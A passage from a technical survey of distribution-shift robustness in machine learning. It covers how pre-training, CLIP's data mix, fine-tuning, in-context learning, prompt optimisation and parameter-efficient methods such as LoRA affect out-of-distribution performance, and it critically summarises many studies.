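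The theorem concerns directions rather than single features, so it also applies to spurious correlations. Suppose that every training photograph shows a cat indoors or a dog outdoors, and let x₂ now describe the animal's shape by day. Then x₁ = x₂ throughout the training set, so each training step changes both weights by the same amount and w₂ − w₁ keeps its initial value. This difference is also the model's score for a cat outdoors, where x = (−1, 1). Pre-training can therefore protect a model against a perfect spurious correlation if the pre-trained weights favour shape over setting. If the training data include even a few cats outdoors, the difference is no longer fixed, and with enough training the data will determine it.

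### Testing the rule on images

A shift is "in-support" if every OOD input could plausibly have come from the ID data, and "out-of-support" if some could not. These terms correspond closely to correlation shift and diversity shift in *OoD-Bench*. Cohen-Wang and colleagues altered ImageNet to make two shifts of each type and fine-tuned two pre-trained models on each shift.

| Shift | Training images | Test images | Type | Effective robustness from pre-training |
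|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious tint | Half have a colour tint specific to their class, half a random tint | Random tints | In-support | Close to zero |
| Class frequency | 500 classes are four times as common as the other 500 | The frequencies are reversed | In-support | Close to zero |
| Unseen tint | No tint | Random tints | Out-of-support | Substantial |
| Flip | Upright | Upside down | Out-of-support | Substantial |

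The two tint experiments are the most informative because both use test images with the same random tints. Pre-training helped when the fine-tuning images had no tints, but not when they had tints that were correlated with the classes.

Pre-training did give some effective robustness when 90% of the training images had the tint of their class. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that images with any other tint were then rare enough to be almost out-of-support. The cat example, where the correlation is perfect, is the extreme case. Very light fine-tuning of CLIP also preserved some robustness to the spurious tint, but accuracy was lower on both ID and OOD data.

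Natural shifts are harder to classify, since a collection of sketches may contain a few that look like photographs. The researchers trained a classifier to tell ImageNet pictures from those in another collection, and used it to estimate the ratio of each picture's probability in ImageNet to its probability in the other collection. They counted a picture as in-support if this ratio was at least 0.2. On ImageNet Sketch and ImageNet-R (paintings, cartoons and other artworks), pre-trained models had much higher effective robustness on the out-of-support pictures than on the in-support ones. The difference shrank but remained when the researchers reweighted the pictures to make both groups equally difficult.

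This evidence is weaker than that from the tint experiments. The estimate for in-support sketches rests on only 162 of the 50,889 pictures. ImageNetV2 also fits the rule poorly, because pre-training hardly helped on the 8,080 of its 10,000 photographs that the classifier put in the out-of-support group. Cohen-Wang and colleagues reply that the photographs look so much like ImageNet that extrapolation is probably not the problem, and that ImageNetV2 may contain harder examples. That is plausible, but it means that their test for support does not reliably show where pre-training will help.

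If pre-training and methods against bias fix different failures, combining them should fix both. The researchers tested this on FMoW, where models train on satellite images from 2002 to 2012 and classify images from 2016 and 2017. A model must extrapolate to later years and also do well in regions with few training images. Pre-training with CLIP and retraining the final layer on data that gave each region equal weight each improved accuracy in the worst region over the baseline, and doing both improved it most. The two methods corrected errors on mostly different images, and the combination corrected most of the errors that either one did. On an artificial shift that combined tints with black borders, the combination had the highest OOD accuracy but not the highest effective robustness.

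Language models can also pick up biases from fine-tuning data. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned on financial advice from right-leaning Reddit users. Despite its broad pre-training, the model drifted to the right on unrelated political topics. A method that blocks some of the changes during fine-tuning more than halved this drift and improved the financial advice.

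Pre-training can also make extrapolation worse. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite a model pre-trained on ImageNet, which has a tennis ball class, and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, which does not. The fine-tuned model was still highly sensitive to tennis balls in a picture, while a model trained only on CIFAR-10 was not. In the logistic regression, this corresponds to a bad initial value of w₂, which fine-tuning does not change.

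### A small dataset without the bias

A developer could remove a bias from the fine-tuning data, but this takes a lot of work for a large dataset. Cohen-Wang and colleagues argue that pre-training can reduce this work, because if the pre-trained model can already extrapolate, the fine-tuning data must be unbiased but doesn't have to be large or diverse.

They tried this on the hair-colour task in CelebA, where 24% of the women but only 2% of the men are blond. They used an image-editing model to change the hair in photographs of women from blond to brown or black, or the other way round. They kept only the changes inside the hair region and put both versions of each photograph in the dataset. Age, gender and everything else about the person then gave no information about the label.

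A CLIP model fine-tuned on 64 of these images, half of them edited, had high accuracy and high effective robustness on the worst group. The same model fine-tuned on all of CelebA had very little effective robustness. Models trained from scratch on the edited images were robust too, but needed many more examples to reach a similar accuracy. They also generalised less well from women to men, who were not in the dataset.

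Data efficiency plays a different role here than in the "cat" argument. Needing fewer examples helped robustness only indirectly, by making an unbiased dataset small enough to produce. The developers still had to know something about the task, though perhaps less than other methods require. They had to know what defines the label so that they could change only the hair, but they did not have to list every misleading feature. A simpler dataset with equal numbers of blond and non-blond women also worked, though not as well as the edited pairs.

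The figure of 64 understates the work involved. To choose the training settings, the researchers averaged results over 32 datasets of that size, drawn from a pool of 16,000 original and edited images. They also had masks that marked the hair in each photograph. Hair colour is unusually easy to edit, and making a matching pair of X-rays with and without a disease would be harder.

### Where CLIP's robustness came from

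The rule does not specify which pre-training data help with extrapolation. CLIP is the best-studied case. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the amount of training data, the mix of images, learning from captions, the text prompts used for classification, and the contrastive loss, which rewards the model for matching each image with its own caption.

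To isolate the effect of captions, they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs from Flickr, then trained some models on captions and others on class labels with exactly the same images. The caption-trained models followed roughly the same line as ordinary ImageNet models, so learning from captions did not make them more robust. However, these models were much weaker than CLIP, and the best got only 31.5% on ImageNet.

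A second experiment removed most of the language from CLIP's training. Using 15 million captioned images, the researchers first trained a model on the images alone, then fine-tuned it with labels found by a simple search for class names in the captions. Its accuracy was similar to that of a model trained with CLIP's method. The amount of data was already an unlikely cause of CLIP's robustness, since Miller and colleagues had found that models trained on smaller samples stayed on the same line. Fang and colleagues conclude that the main cause is the diverse mix of images. Captions helped indirectly, because they let OpenAI train on images that nobody had sorted into classes.

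In the same work, ordinary models lost about 12 points on ImageNetV2 and zero-shot CLIP lost about 6. This seems to conflict with Cohen-Wang and colleagues' experiments, in which fine-tuned models gained almost nothing on ImageNetV2 from pre-training. Both results can hold if part of the usual loss comes from patterns specific to ImageNet, which a zero-shot model has not learned but would learn during fine-tuning.

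If composition matters more than amount, adding data could reduce robustness. *Quality Not Quantity* (2022) compared CLIP models trained on several sources of web images. Models trained on a mix of sources had effective robustness between that of models trained on each source alone, so a developer with one good source could lose robustness by adding a worse one.

Sarridis and colleagues found a larger role for the amount of data. Training dataset size was clearly related to worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars (rank correlation 0.41), but model size was not. The choice of data also mattered. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a carefully filtered dataset, averaged 78.7% on the worst group, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered dataset of similar size. These models also differed in architecture, but models trained on curated or larger datasets still tended to do better when architecture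 was held fixed. More training text also made RoBERTa more robust on two of three language tasks, so the amount of data may matter in some settings even if it does not explain CLIP's robustness.

UrbanCars measures how much models rely on misleading clues. These models were used zero-shot, so any bias they had must have come from pre-training, and better pre-training data could reduce it. The rule that pre-training does not fix such reliance is about biases in fine-tuning data.

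### Whether the test images were new to CLIP

CLIP may also be robust because its training data contained the test images or images much like them. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) examined LAION-400M, an open dataset similar in size to CLIP's. This dataset contains near-duplicates of 3.1% of the pictures in ImageNet Sketch, while the ImageNet training set contains near-duplicates of 0.04%. A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M correctly classified 69% of the duplicated sketches and 35% of the sketches with no similar training image.

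The researchers then retrained CLIP without the closest matches. For each image in ImageNet Sketch, they deleted from a training set of about 200 million LAION images plus ImageNet every image that was more similar to it than anything in ImageNet. This removed 8.3 million images, but accuracy on ImageNet Sketch fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%. A model trained on ImageNet alone with the same in-distribution accuracy would get about 14%. Close matches therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

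Deleting sketches that resemble the test sketches still leaves many other drawings. A model could learn what drawings look like from sketches of other animals and apply this to a dog. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) estimated that at least 7.9% of the 200 million LAION images, or about 16 million, were drawings, paintings or other renditions. After the earlier study removed the closest matches to six test sets, at least 6.4% of the remaining images were still renditions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues built a dataset of 57 million natural images without renditions and trained CLIP on it. This model did noticeably worse on renditions, which means that much of CLIP's apparent extrapolation to sketches depended on having seen that style before.

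This narrows what "pre-training helps with extrapolation" can mean. Sketches are OOD relative to ImageNet's labelled photographs, but CLIP's pre-training data included them. In the logistic regression, the pre-trained model had a useful value of w₂ because its pre-training data included cats at night. If those data had also contained only daytime photographs, nothing in them would have led the model to a useful value. A hospital that stains its slides in an unusual way would therefore want to know whether the pre-training data include similar slides, not only how many images they contain.

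### Large pre-training sets and small fine-tuning sets

Models with the broadest pre-training may also have the most robustness to lose during fine-tuning. In *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness After Fine-Tuning*, Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) introduced ImageNet-RIB, a benchmark of eight ImageNet variants. They fine-tuned a model on each variant separately and measured how its accuracy changed on the other seven. The average change is a form of relative robustness.

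The table gives average accuracy on the eight variants for models with the same architecture. All had already been trained on ImageNet after their initial pre-training. AugReg is a training recipe with extra image alterations and regularisation, and linear probing retrains only the final layer.

| Pre-training data | Images | Before fine-tuning | After ordinary fine-tuning | Change | Change with linear probing |
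|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, AugReg | 1.3 million | 41.8 | 43.1 | +1.3 | +0.7 |
| ImageNet-21k | 14 million | 48.9 | 48.8 | −0.1 | +0.4 |
| ImageNet-21k, AugReg | 14 million | 56.6 | 51.1 | −5.5 | −0.3 |
| OpenAI's CLIP data | 400 million | 60.6 | 22.6 | −38.0 | −2.0 |
| LAION-2B | 2 billion | 60.4 | 22.3 | −38.1 | −2.0 |

The two models with the most pre-training data started out the most robust and ended up far behind the others. In a smaller CLIP architecture, the drop grew with the amount of pre-training data, from 7.3 points with 100 million LAION images to 23.8 with 400 million and 33.0 with two billion. CLIP's training method alone therefore does not explain the result. A higher starting point does not explain it either, because the ImageNet-21k model with AugReg started only about four points lower and lost much less.

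The size of the fine-tuning set seems to matter most. When Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned the LAION-2B model on small samples of the ImageNet training set, accuracy fell on both ImageNet and its out-of-distribution variants. Changing the learning rate or the length of training did not prevent this, and they could not identify the mechanism.

These losses are larger than other studies suggest. Cohen-Wang and colleagues got an accurate, robust model by fine-tuning CLIP on just 64 images, but they searched for good training settings, whereas Hwang and colleagues' main experiments used the same settings for every model. A developer would also probably notice a collapse that lowers ID accuracy. The results are therefore better evidence that standard fine-tuning can ruin a broadly pre-trained model than that broad pre-training is a disadvantage. They also show a limit of the logistic regression,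 in which fine-tuning cannot damage what pre-training taught the model about unfamiliar inputs. Fine-tuning a neural network can do this damage because it distorts the features themselves.

### Physics models

Most of this evidence comes from images, but researchers have also built broadly pre-trained models that forecast physical systems such as waves, fluids and chemical reactions. In *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested five architectures, each with one version trained from scratch and three pre-trained versions of different sizes. They ran every combination of these models with eight kinds of physical system, three mixtures of training data, 25 test conditions and five forecast metrics, for a total of 60,000 measurements.

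The 25 test conditions combine five speeds with five levels of complexity in the starting state. Only three appear in training. The researchers changed the speed by keeping every frame of a simulation, every second frame, and so on up to every fifth. The slowest and fastest speeds lie outside the training range, as do the simplest and most complex starting states.

Pre-training had no consistent benefit. In 15 of the 40 combinations of architecture and physical system, the pre-trained model had a larger average error over the grid than a model of the same size trained from scratch. Pre-training cut the Poseidon architecture's error by 38% on a swirling fluid that gradually slows down, but nearly tripled it on a spreading population. The tripling exaggerates the harm, since the typical error on the spreading population was only about 1% under familiar conditions.

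Larger models were generally more useful. The largest of the three pre-trained sizes did best in 23 of the 40 combinations, but the smallest did better in a quarter of its comparisons with a larger version.

Chu and colleagues also calculated how much each shift multiplies a model's error:

shift damage = error in a test condition / average error in the three training conditions

When the speed was unfamiliar, whether or not the starting state was too, average shift damage was 3.24 for models trained from scratch, 4.22 for small pre-trained models and 6.28 for large ones. Shift damage is a ratio that can rise just because error in familiar conditions falls, so these averages don't by themselves show that pre-training and size make models less robust. For example, a model whose error goes from 0.01 to 0.06 has greater shift damage than one whose error goes from 0.02 to 0.08, but it is more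 accurate in both conditions.

The same problem affects the results on the choice of training data. Compared with a simpler mixture, a mixture with more complex examples raised shift damage at unfamiliar speeds from 4.33 to 4.98. But it lowered the error at those speeds from 0.436 to 0.424, and the error in the training conditions from 0.240 to 0.224. More complex data improved the forecasts a little under the shift and more in familiar conditions.

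The comparison of pre-trained models with models trained from scratch does not have this problem, because it uses the errors themselves. But it averages over all 25 conditions, so it cannot show whether pre-training helped specifically with extrapolation. Chu and colleagues also did not relate the failures to each model's pre-training data. The work on CLIP suggests checking this first, since a model pre-trained mostly on smooth, slow systems may have learned little that applies to waves.

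## Prompting and in-context learning

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, and in Hwang and colleagues' experiments this removed much of the robustness CLIP had gained from pre-training. Prompting can adapt a model to a task without changing those weights. In early tests, prompted language models were more robust than fine-tuned ones, but later comparisons have given mixed results.

### Three ways to use a prompt

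A prompt turns a classification task into predicting a word. The table shows three ways to classify the review "The jokes fall flat".

| Form | Text the model receives | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot use | Review: The jokes fall flat. Sentiment: | Unchanged |
| In-context learning | Review: A warm, clever film. Sentiment: positive. Review: Two wasted hours. Sentiment: negative. Review: The jokes fall flat. Sentiment: | Unchanged |
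| Prompt-based fine-tuning | Review: The jokes fall flat. Sentiment: | Trained beforehand on labelled reviews in this format |

In each case, the developer compares the probabilities that the model gives to "positive" and "negative" as the next word:

P(positive) = p("positive") / (p("positive") + p("negative"))

If the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.02 and "negative" 0.06, the classifier estimates a 25% chance that the review is positive and labels it negative. It ignores the remaining 0.92, which the model gave to other words.

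### Why prompts might preserve robustness

All three forms keep the pre-trained output layer, which standard fine-tuning replaces with an untrained one. The pre-trained layer already connects the word "negative" with many kinds of complaints, including some that don't appear in the labelled reviews.

Prompts can also limit the model's exposure to ID data and its spurious correlations, though prompt-based fine-tuning can use any number of examples.

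In-context learning may also involve less learning than its name suggests. *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2023) analyses a model whose pre-training text is a mixture of many hidden tasks. It proves that, under mild assumptions, such a model can pick up one of these tasks efficiently from examples in its prompt. In this setting, the examples mostly identify the task, and the ability to do it comes from pre-training.

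Bayes' rule shows how this could work. Suppose a model starts with odds of 1 to 4 that the task is to label sentiment rather than topic. Each example's label has a probability of 0.9 if the task is sentiment and 0.5 if it is topic, so each example multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. The odds in favour of sentiment are about 2.6 to 1 after four examples and 28 to 1 after eight. The model can then use everything it has learned about sentiment, so it doesn't matter much if all eight examples were short reviews.

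The same calculation shows a weakness of learning from examples that fit more than one task. If every positive example is long and every negative one is short, the labels fit "judge the length" as well as "judge the sentiment". More examples of this kind don't change the odds between the two tasks, so the model's choice depends on which task it assigned the higher probability before the examples.

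Real models do more than pick from a fixed list of tasks. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2023) found that predictions almost always depend on the labels in the prompt, and that models can learn truly novel tasks this way. But the models struggled to fully overcome preferences from pre-training, which help under a distribution shift only if they are right for the new data.

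### A test of 350 question-answering models

*Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) was the broadest early test. It evaluated over 350 models with 11 million to 175 billion parameters. The ID data came from SQuAD and the OOD data from 15 other datasets, including news articles, Amazon reviews, film plots, school science questions and medical articles. It measured performance by F1 score, which gives partial credit for an answer that shares words with the correct one. Humans score about 95 on SQuAD.

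The baseline for effective robustness was fitted to fully fine-tuned models, which had a new output layer that marks where the answer starts and ends in the passage. Zero-shot and in-context models lay well above this baseline.

The in-context models were still not the most accurate on OOD data. The model with the best SQuAD score, which was fully fine-tuned, did about as well as the best in-context model on average across the 15 OOD datasets, and scored more than 10 points higher on SQuAD. Awadalla and colleagues accordingly list the ID performance of in-context learning as something to improve.

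Among models fine-tuned on a few examples, those with a prompt were more robust than those with a new output layer, which stayed near the baseline. Robustness also depended on the amount of fine-tuning data. As the number of SQuAD examples increased from 16 to 1,024, prompt-tuned GPT models got better on SQuAD but their effective robustness fell.

This fits the idea that exposure to ID data makes models specialise. But effective robustness is hard to interpret for zero-shot models, because SQuAD is no more in-distribution for them than the other datasets are. Fine-tuning raises the SQuAD score in particular, which widens the gap to the other datasets even if scores on those datasets don't fall.

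The choice of baseline also partly explains why Awadalla and colleagues seem to disagree with Liu, Kumar and colleagues, who found that zero-shot models were no more robust than models with prompt-based fine-tuning. Awadalla and colleagues compared zero-shot models mainly with fully fine-tuned ones, and their prompt-tuned models were also above the baseline when there were few examples.

#### What made no difference

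Most other choices that Awadalla and colleagues tested had little effect on robustness. Fine-tuned models of three broad architectures followed the same trend, and among fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2 models, size was not strongly correlated with effective robustness. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning was not noticeably more or less robust than training all the weights, although freezing most of a model might seem likely to preserve what it learned in pre-training.

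RXF and FreeLB, two adversarial training methods designed for robustness, also made no noticeable difference. The researchers suggest that earlier work may have reached different conclusions because it did not test these methods on question answering.

#### SearchQA and other exceptions

The advantage of prompting did not extend to SearchQA, a dataset that pairs questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!* with passages from Google searches. Most zero-shot and in-context models had no extra robustness there, and one description of the results puts these models below the fine-tuned ones. GPT-J and OPT-175B, two larger language models, did better than the rest. Improving a fine-tuned model's SQuAD score also raised its SearchQA score less than its scores on other datasets.

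Fine-tuned models improved quickly on DROP, whose questions often require arithmetic, once they passed a SQuAD score of about 70. All models did nearly as well on a set of new Wikipedia passages as on SQuAD, which left little room to improve robustness.

The study has some limits as evidence about prompting in general. Every adapted model used SQuAD, and most fine-tuned models were trained only once. The largest in-context models also differ from the fine-tuned ones in size and pre-training as well as in adaptation method.

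### Comparing methods on the same model

Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, removed that last problem. They used seven OPT models, which range from 125 million to 30 billion parameters and share the same pre-training data, and gave fine-tuning and in-context learning the same 16 examples. The ID data came from two NLI datasets, MultiNLI and RTE. The OOD data were the part of HANS in which the hypothesis uses only words from the premise.

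The table shows how many percentage points higher average OOD accuracy was with prompt-based fine-tuning than with in-context learning. The researchers used ID accuracy to decide when to stop fine-tuning.

| OPT model | Trained on RTE | Trained on MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7 billion parameters | +12 | +9 |
| 13 billion | +11 | +8 |
| 30 billion | −2 | 0 |

Mosbach and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned models generalise as well as in-context ones, or better. The table supports the claim that they do as well more than the claim that they do better. The smaller models could hardly do the task in context, with OOD accuracy close to what they would get by always giving the most common answer. At 30 billion parameters, in-context learning began to work and the lead of fine-tuning disappeared, though in-context learning generalised well in only four of ten runs on MultiNLI.

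The paper's stronger claims for fine-tuning the largest model come from runs in which the researchers chose the stopping point by OOD accuracy. They show that this needs little data, since accuracy on 50 OOD examples had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy on the full test set over the course of training. But a developer can only collect those examples after finding out what the shift is, so this is a task-specific choice.

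Mosbach and colleagues also found that more training examples improved OOD accuracy in larger models. This is compatible with the fall in effective robustness that Awadalla and colleagues found, because OOD accuracy can rise by less than the baseline predicts.

#### Artificial languages

*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* made a more controlled comparison and found the two methods almost equal on OOD languages. A grammar generates strings of tokens such as digits, so no model can have seen the task in pre-training. The researchers changed one to five of the grammar's rules to make five OOD languages increasingly far from the original. They tested whether a model gave valid strings a higher probability than strings with one small error.

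Both methods did well only on the nearest of the five languages, so they were equally good OOD mostly because both failed once the grammar had changed by more than one rule. In-context learning was also more sensitive to which tokens the language used, and did worst with tokens that are rare in pre-training text. This is expected if in-context learning depends on recognising familiar material.

When the researchers repeated the comparison on MultiNLI, fine-tuning did better on OOD data, as in Mosbach and colleagues' experiments. So the two methods can rank differently on different tasks even within one paper. The researchers also criticise Awadalla and colleagues for fine-tuning for only two to five passes through the data. That could matter a lot for models trained on 16 examples, but a few passes are normal for SQuAD, which has tens of thousands of training questions.

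#### Facts in the prompt and facts in the weights

The best results for in-context learning come from Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They tested whether a model can use new facts in ways that its training data do not show. For example, one dataset contains statements such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and the model must choose "glon are less dangerous than femp" over the opposite. The words are invented so that the answer cannot come from earlier training. The researchers either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on the statements or put them all in its prompt. For the largest datasets, they used a random eighth of the documents because the model handled very long prompts poorly.

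In-context learning and fine-tuning differed most on descriptions of fictional celebrities. The model learned statements that gave the name before the description, and then had to pick the name that matched a description. In-context learning was almost perfect, while fine-tuning scored close to zero because the model always picked wrong names that had come at the end of sentences in training.

In-context learning also did better on simple logical deductions. Its advantage was smaller, though still noticeable, on the dangerous femp and similar comparisons. It was also smaller on a larger set of invented facts about 110 categories, where fine-tuned models could reverse some facts, perhaps because related facts gave them another way to reach the answer. When the training data stated only a new category's parent category, models struggled to infer the new category's properties with either method.

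This test differs from labelling reviews or sentence pairs. In-context learning puts the relevant statement in the prompt, while a fine-tuned model has to recall it. The result is strong evidence for putting facts in the prompt when questions will take an unexpected form. It is weaker evidence on whether eight labelled film reviews make a model robust to a new source of reviews.

Lampinen and colleagues also improved fine-tuning by having a language model draw inferences from the training data in context and adding these inferences to the data. Fine-tuning then matched in-context learning and often beat it. Part of the method is general, since the researchers prompted the model to link each document to the others. But their instructions for rewriting single sentences included examples of reversals, which were among the things they planned to test. A developer who did not expect reversed questions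 might not have included those examples.

These studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Prompting has a clear advantage when the model must reuse facts that fit in the prompt. When the model must learn to classify from a few examples, fine-tuning is about as robust in larger models and much better in models too small to learn in context. *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs* (Raja and Vats, 2025) gives an extreme example of such small models. With five examples in the prompt, three small GPT-2 models classified between 48.5% and 53.5% of IMDb reviews correctly, which is close to guessing. After fine-tuning, they classified between 82% and 87% correctly. The fine-tuned scores are surprisingly high for five examples, and the test set had only 200 reviews.

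### Tasks outside the pre-training distribution

If in-context learning mostly selects among known tasks, it should fail on a task unlike any in pre-training. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, tested this on small transformers that they trained from scratch. Each task is a linear function

y = w · x + noise

where w is a direction in ten-dimensional space. The prompt contains pairs of x and y, and the model has to predict y for a new x.

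Each pre-training task had a w whose direction lay within an angle φ of a fixed "pole", so a larger φ made the tasks more diverse. At φ = 15° all the tasks were similar, and at 180° they covered every direction. Up to about 120°, the models did well on new tasks from the range they had trained on and worse outside it. Beyond that, they did almost equally well in every direction, including directions that pre-training had left out. With noisy data, the change came at about 135°.

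This result is striking because a predictor that made ideal use of its pre-training distribution could not achieve it. Such a predictor would give zero probability to any w outside the range, however well that w fitted the prompt. The more diverse models behaved much like ordinary least squares, a general method that fits the examples without favouring any direction.

However, in ten dimensions, about 94% of all directions lie within 120° of the pole, and more than 99% lie within 135°. The models therefore became fully general only after pre-training had covered nearly every kind of task, although the missing directions were up to 60° from the nearest one in training. They began to generalise partially much earlier, at about 45°, which covers less than 1% of directions.

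The number of tasks mattered too. Models pre-trained on few tasks memorised them. Models pre-trained on many similar tasks could solve new tasks of the same kind. They could solve other new tasks only when the pre-training tasks were both numerous and varied.

Specialisation also helped when the prompt contained few examples. Models trained on a narrow range of tasks beat least squares on familiar tasks because they had learned roughly where w would be. That assumption reduced the number of examples they needed but caused their errors on unfamiliar tasks, so data efficiency and robustness conflict here. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) describes a related theoretical trade-off. Pre-training distributions with heavier tails, which include more unusual tasks, make it easier for the model to select the right task under a shift but worsen its generalisation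 when training data are limited.

Other results on simple functions are less encouraging. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, found that a GPT-2 model may struggle with functions outside its pre-training distribution, and that it behaves as if it were fitting a type of function it learned in pre-training to the new examples. This is compatible with the results on directions, where every task was linear, however far from the pole. Diversity may not be the only limit either, since Zhang and colleagues' bound ties the tolerable shift to the model's capacity.

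A given language task is hard to place on this scale. Large language models are trained on an enormous variety of tasks, but nobody can measure the angle between "judge a film review" and "judge a nurse's notes".

### Sensitivity to wording

A prompt is a design choice, and a small change to it can alter the results. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a 45.48-point gap between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, an older model, which scored 9.38% with its worst prompt. Even models trained to follow instructions did worse with valid phrasings they had not seen in training. The order of the worked examples also matters. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that the best order for one model often fails to transfer to another, though models given hundreds of examples become much less sensitive to order.

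Some of this sensitivity comes from how researchers score the answers. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, gave seven models the same questions in twelve prompt formats. They scored the answers both with the usual automatic rules, such as comparing the probabilities of the answer options, and with another language model that judged whether each answer was correct. On one set of science questions, the standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy across formats was 28 points under the automatic rules and half a point with the judge. The automatic rules had marked down correct answers that the model phrased in an unexpected way.

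(The paper also reports a 17-point range between formats with the judge. That cannot be right, because twelve scores with that range would have a standard deviation of at least 3.5 points.)

A model's average accuracy can stay stable across prompt formats even when the format affects whether individual answers are correct. Human annotators checked a sample of questions from all six datasets and found that the model was consistently right or consistently wrong across the twelve formats on 73% of them. On the other 27%, correctness depended on the format. That share rose to 48% for GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Hua and colleagues treat the agreement as evidence of robustness, which is fair for comparing models on a benchmark. A user who asks a question only once might disagree, since the format they happen to use could determine whether the answer is correct.

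The kind of question matters too. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) separates questions with correct answers from questions about beliefs and values. Earlier work had found that paraphrases and option order can strongly affect a model's responses to questions about beliefs and values.

Sensitivity to prompt wording is also a different problem from sensitivity to new data, since a developer can keep the prompt fixed while the reviews change. Wording matters for distribution shift mainly when a developer picks a prompt because it works on ID data, and that prompt then does badly on OOD data.

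### Shortcuts in the examples

Worked examples can mislead a model without changing its weights. *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* (2023) found that language models pick up shortcuts from the examples in their prompts, sometimes from a pattern that appears only once. Larger models were more likely to use these shortcuts, in both classification and information extraction. The models focused particularly on misleading words near the end of the prompt, and high-quality prompts did not solve the problem.

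As with the bets in *Inverse Scaling*, a short prompt may contain nothing to contradict a misleading pattern.

More examples might help by including some that break the pattern, although even 100 examples from a biased source can all contain the same bias. *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025) reports a large set of experiments that account for memorisation. According to TechTalks (2025), accuracy often peaked at 50 to 100 examples, and the differences between models and between prompting styles shrank with more examples. Chain-of-thought prompting, which has the model write out its reasoning before answering, was often the most accurate style but also the most sensitive to inputs that differed in structure from the examples.

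### Prompts optimised for one distribution

Instead of writing a prompt by hand, developers can have a language model rewrite it repeatedly to correct errors on labelled examples. The weights stay fixed, but the prompt can now overfit. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TextReg*, call this "prompt distributional overfitting". For a prompt p and a new distribution D′, they define the gap

Δ(p; D′) = loss on D′ − loss on the training data

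and say that a prompt overfits when optimisation lowers its training loss while increasing Δ. This gap has the same flaw as the raw drop in accuracy, so it is more useful to check whether performance on D′ gets worse.

In their example, the task is to count objects. The rule "List each item before giving the total" helps with any list. "Count tomatoes as vegetables, not fruits" may correct one training error, but it helps with few other inputs and makes the prompt longer.

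Fu and colleagues tested how well optimised prompts transfer. They optimised prompts on logic puzzles with three objects and on school mathematics problems, then tested them with four language models on puzzles with five or seven objects and on two other sets of arithmetic problems. Prompts from TextGrad, an established optimiser, did worse than a plain instruction to reason step by step in 14 of the 24 combinations of model and test set, better in seven, and equally well in three. The differences ranged from a loss of 10.9 points to a gain of 18.2.

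TextReg, the paper's own method, filters out narrow corrections and discourages unnecessary length. Its prompts beat the plain instruction in 21 of the 24 combinations. The method is general-purpose because it requires no information about the new puzzles. But the researchers optimised the prompts on a model that was not among the four test models, so both the data and the model changed, and the experiment cannot separate their effects on the failures.

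Changing the model alone can affect how well a prompt works. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) optimised prompts for chess puzzles and found that whether a prompt transferred depended on the pair of models. One prompt from a weaker model raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy from 14.49% to 17.59%, but transferred prompts did not help consistently across pairs.

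Developers should expect part of the gain from prompt optimisation to be overfitting, which can disappear on new examples even without distribution shift. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), 17 optimised prompts improved accuracy by an average of 7.9 points on the examples that guided the optimisation and by 5.2 points on new test examples.

It is also possible to optimise a prompt for the worst case. Li (2025), in *DRO-InstructZero*, searches for the instruction v that solves

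max over v of [ min over Q in U of the average score on Q ]

where U is a set of distributions close to the training distribution. Across 32 tasks, average accuracy rose from 71.9% to 75.6% compared with ordinary optimisation, with 18 tasks improving and six getting worse. The abstract advertises a gain of 25 to 30 points on rewriting text in a formal style, but the detailed results show a rise from 63% to 68%. The gains on the 32 tasks are also mostly evidence of better ordinary accuracy, because the test examples came from the same tasks that the prompts were optimised for.

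## Parameter-efficient fine-tuning and weight averaging

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) is a compromise between prompting and full fine-tuning, since it changes only a small set of weights. If full fine-tuning makes models less robust by overwriting what they learned in pre-training, PEFT should do less damage. Another option is to fine-tune the whole model and then average the new weights with the old ones, which undoes part of the change.

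### What PEFT trains

The best-known PEFT method is LoRA, or low-rank adaptation. It freezes a weight matrix W₀ and learns an update that is the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA

A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights. At rank 8, B is 4,096 × 8 and A is 8 × 4,096, so LoRA trains 2 × 8 × 4,096 = 65,536 weights, or about 0.4% as many. The rank is the number of independent directions in which the update can change the layer's output. One of the two thin matrices starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the pre-trained model.

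Adapters are small trainable networks inserted into a model's frozen layers. Prefix tuning trains a few vectors that each layer receives before the real input.

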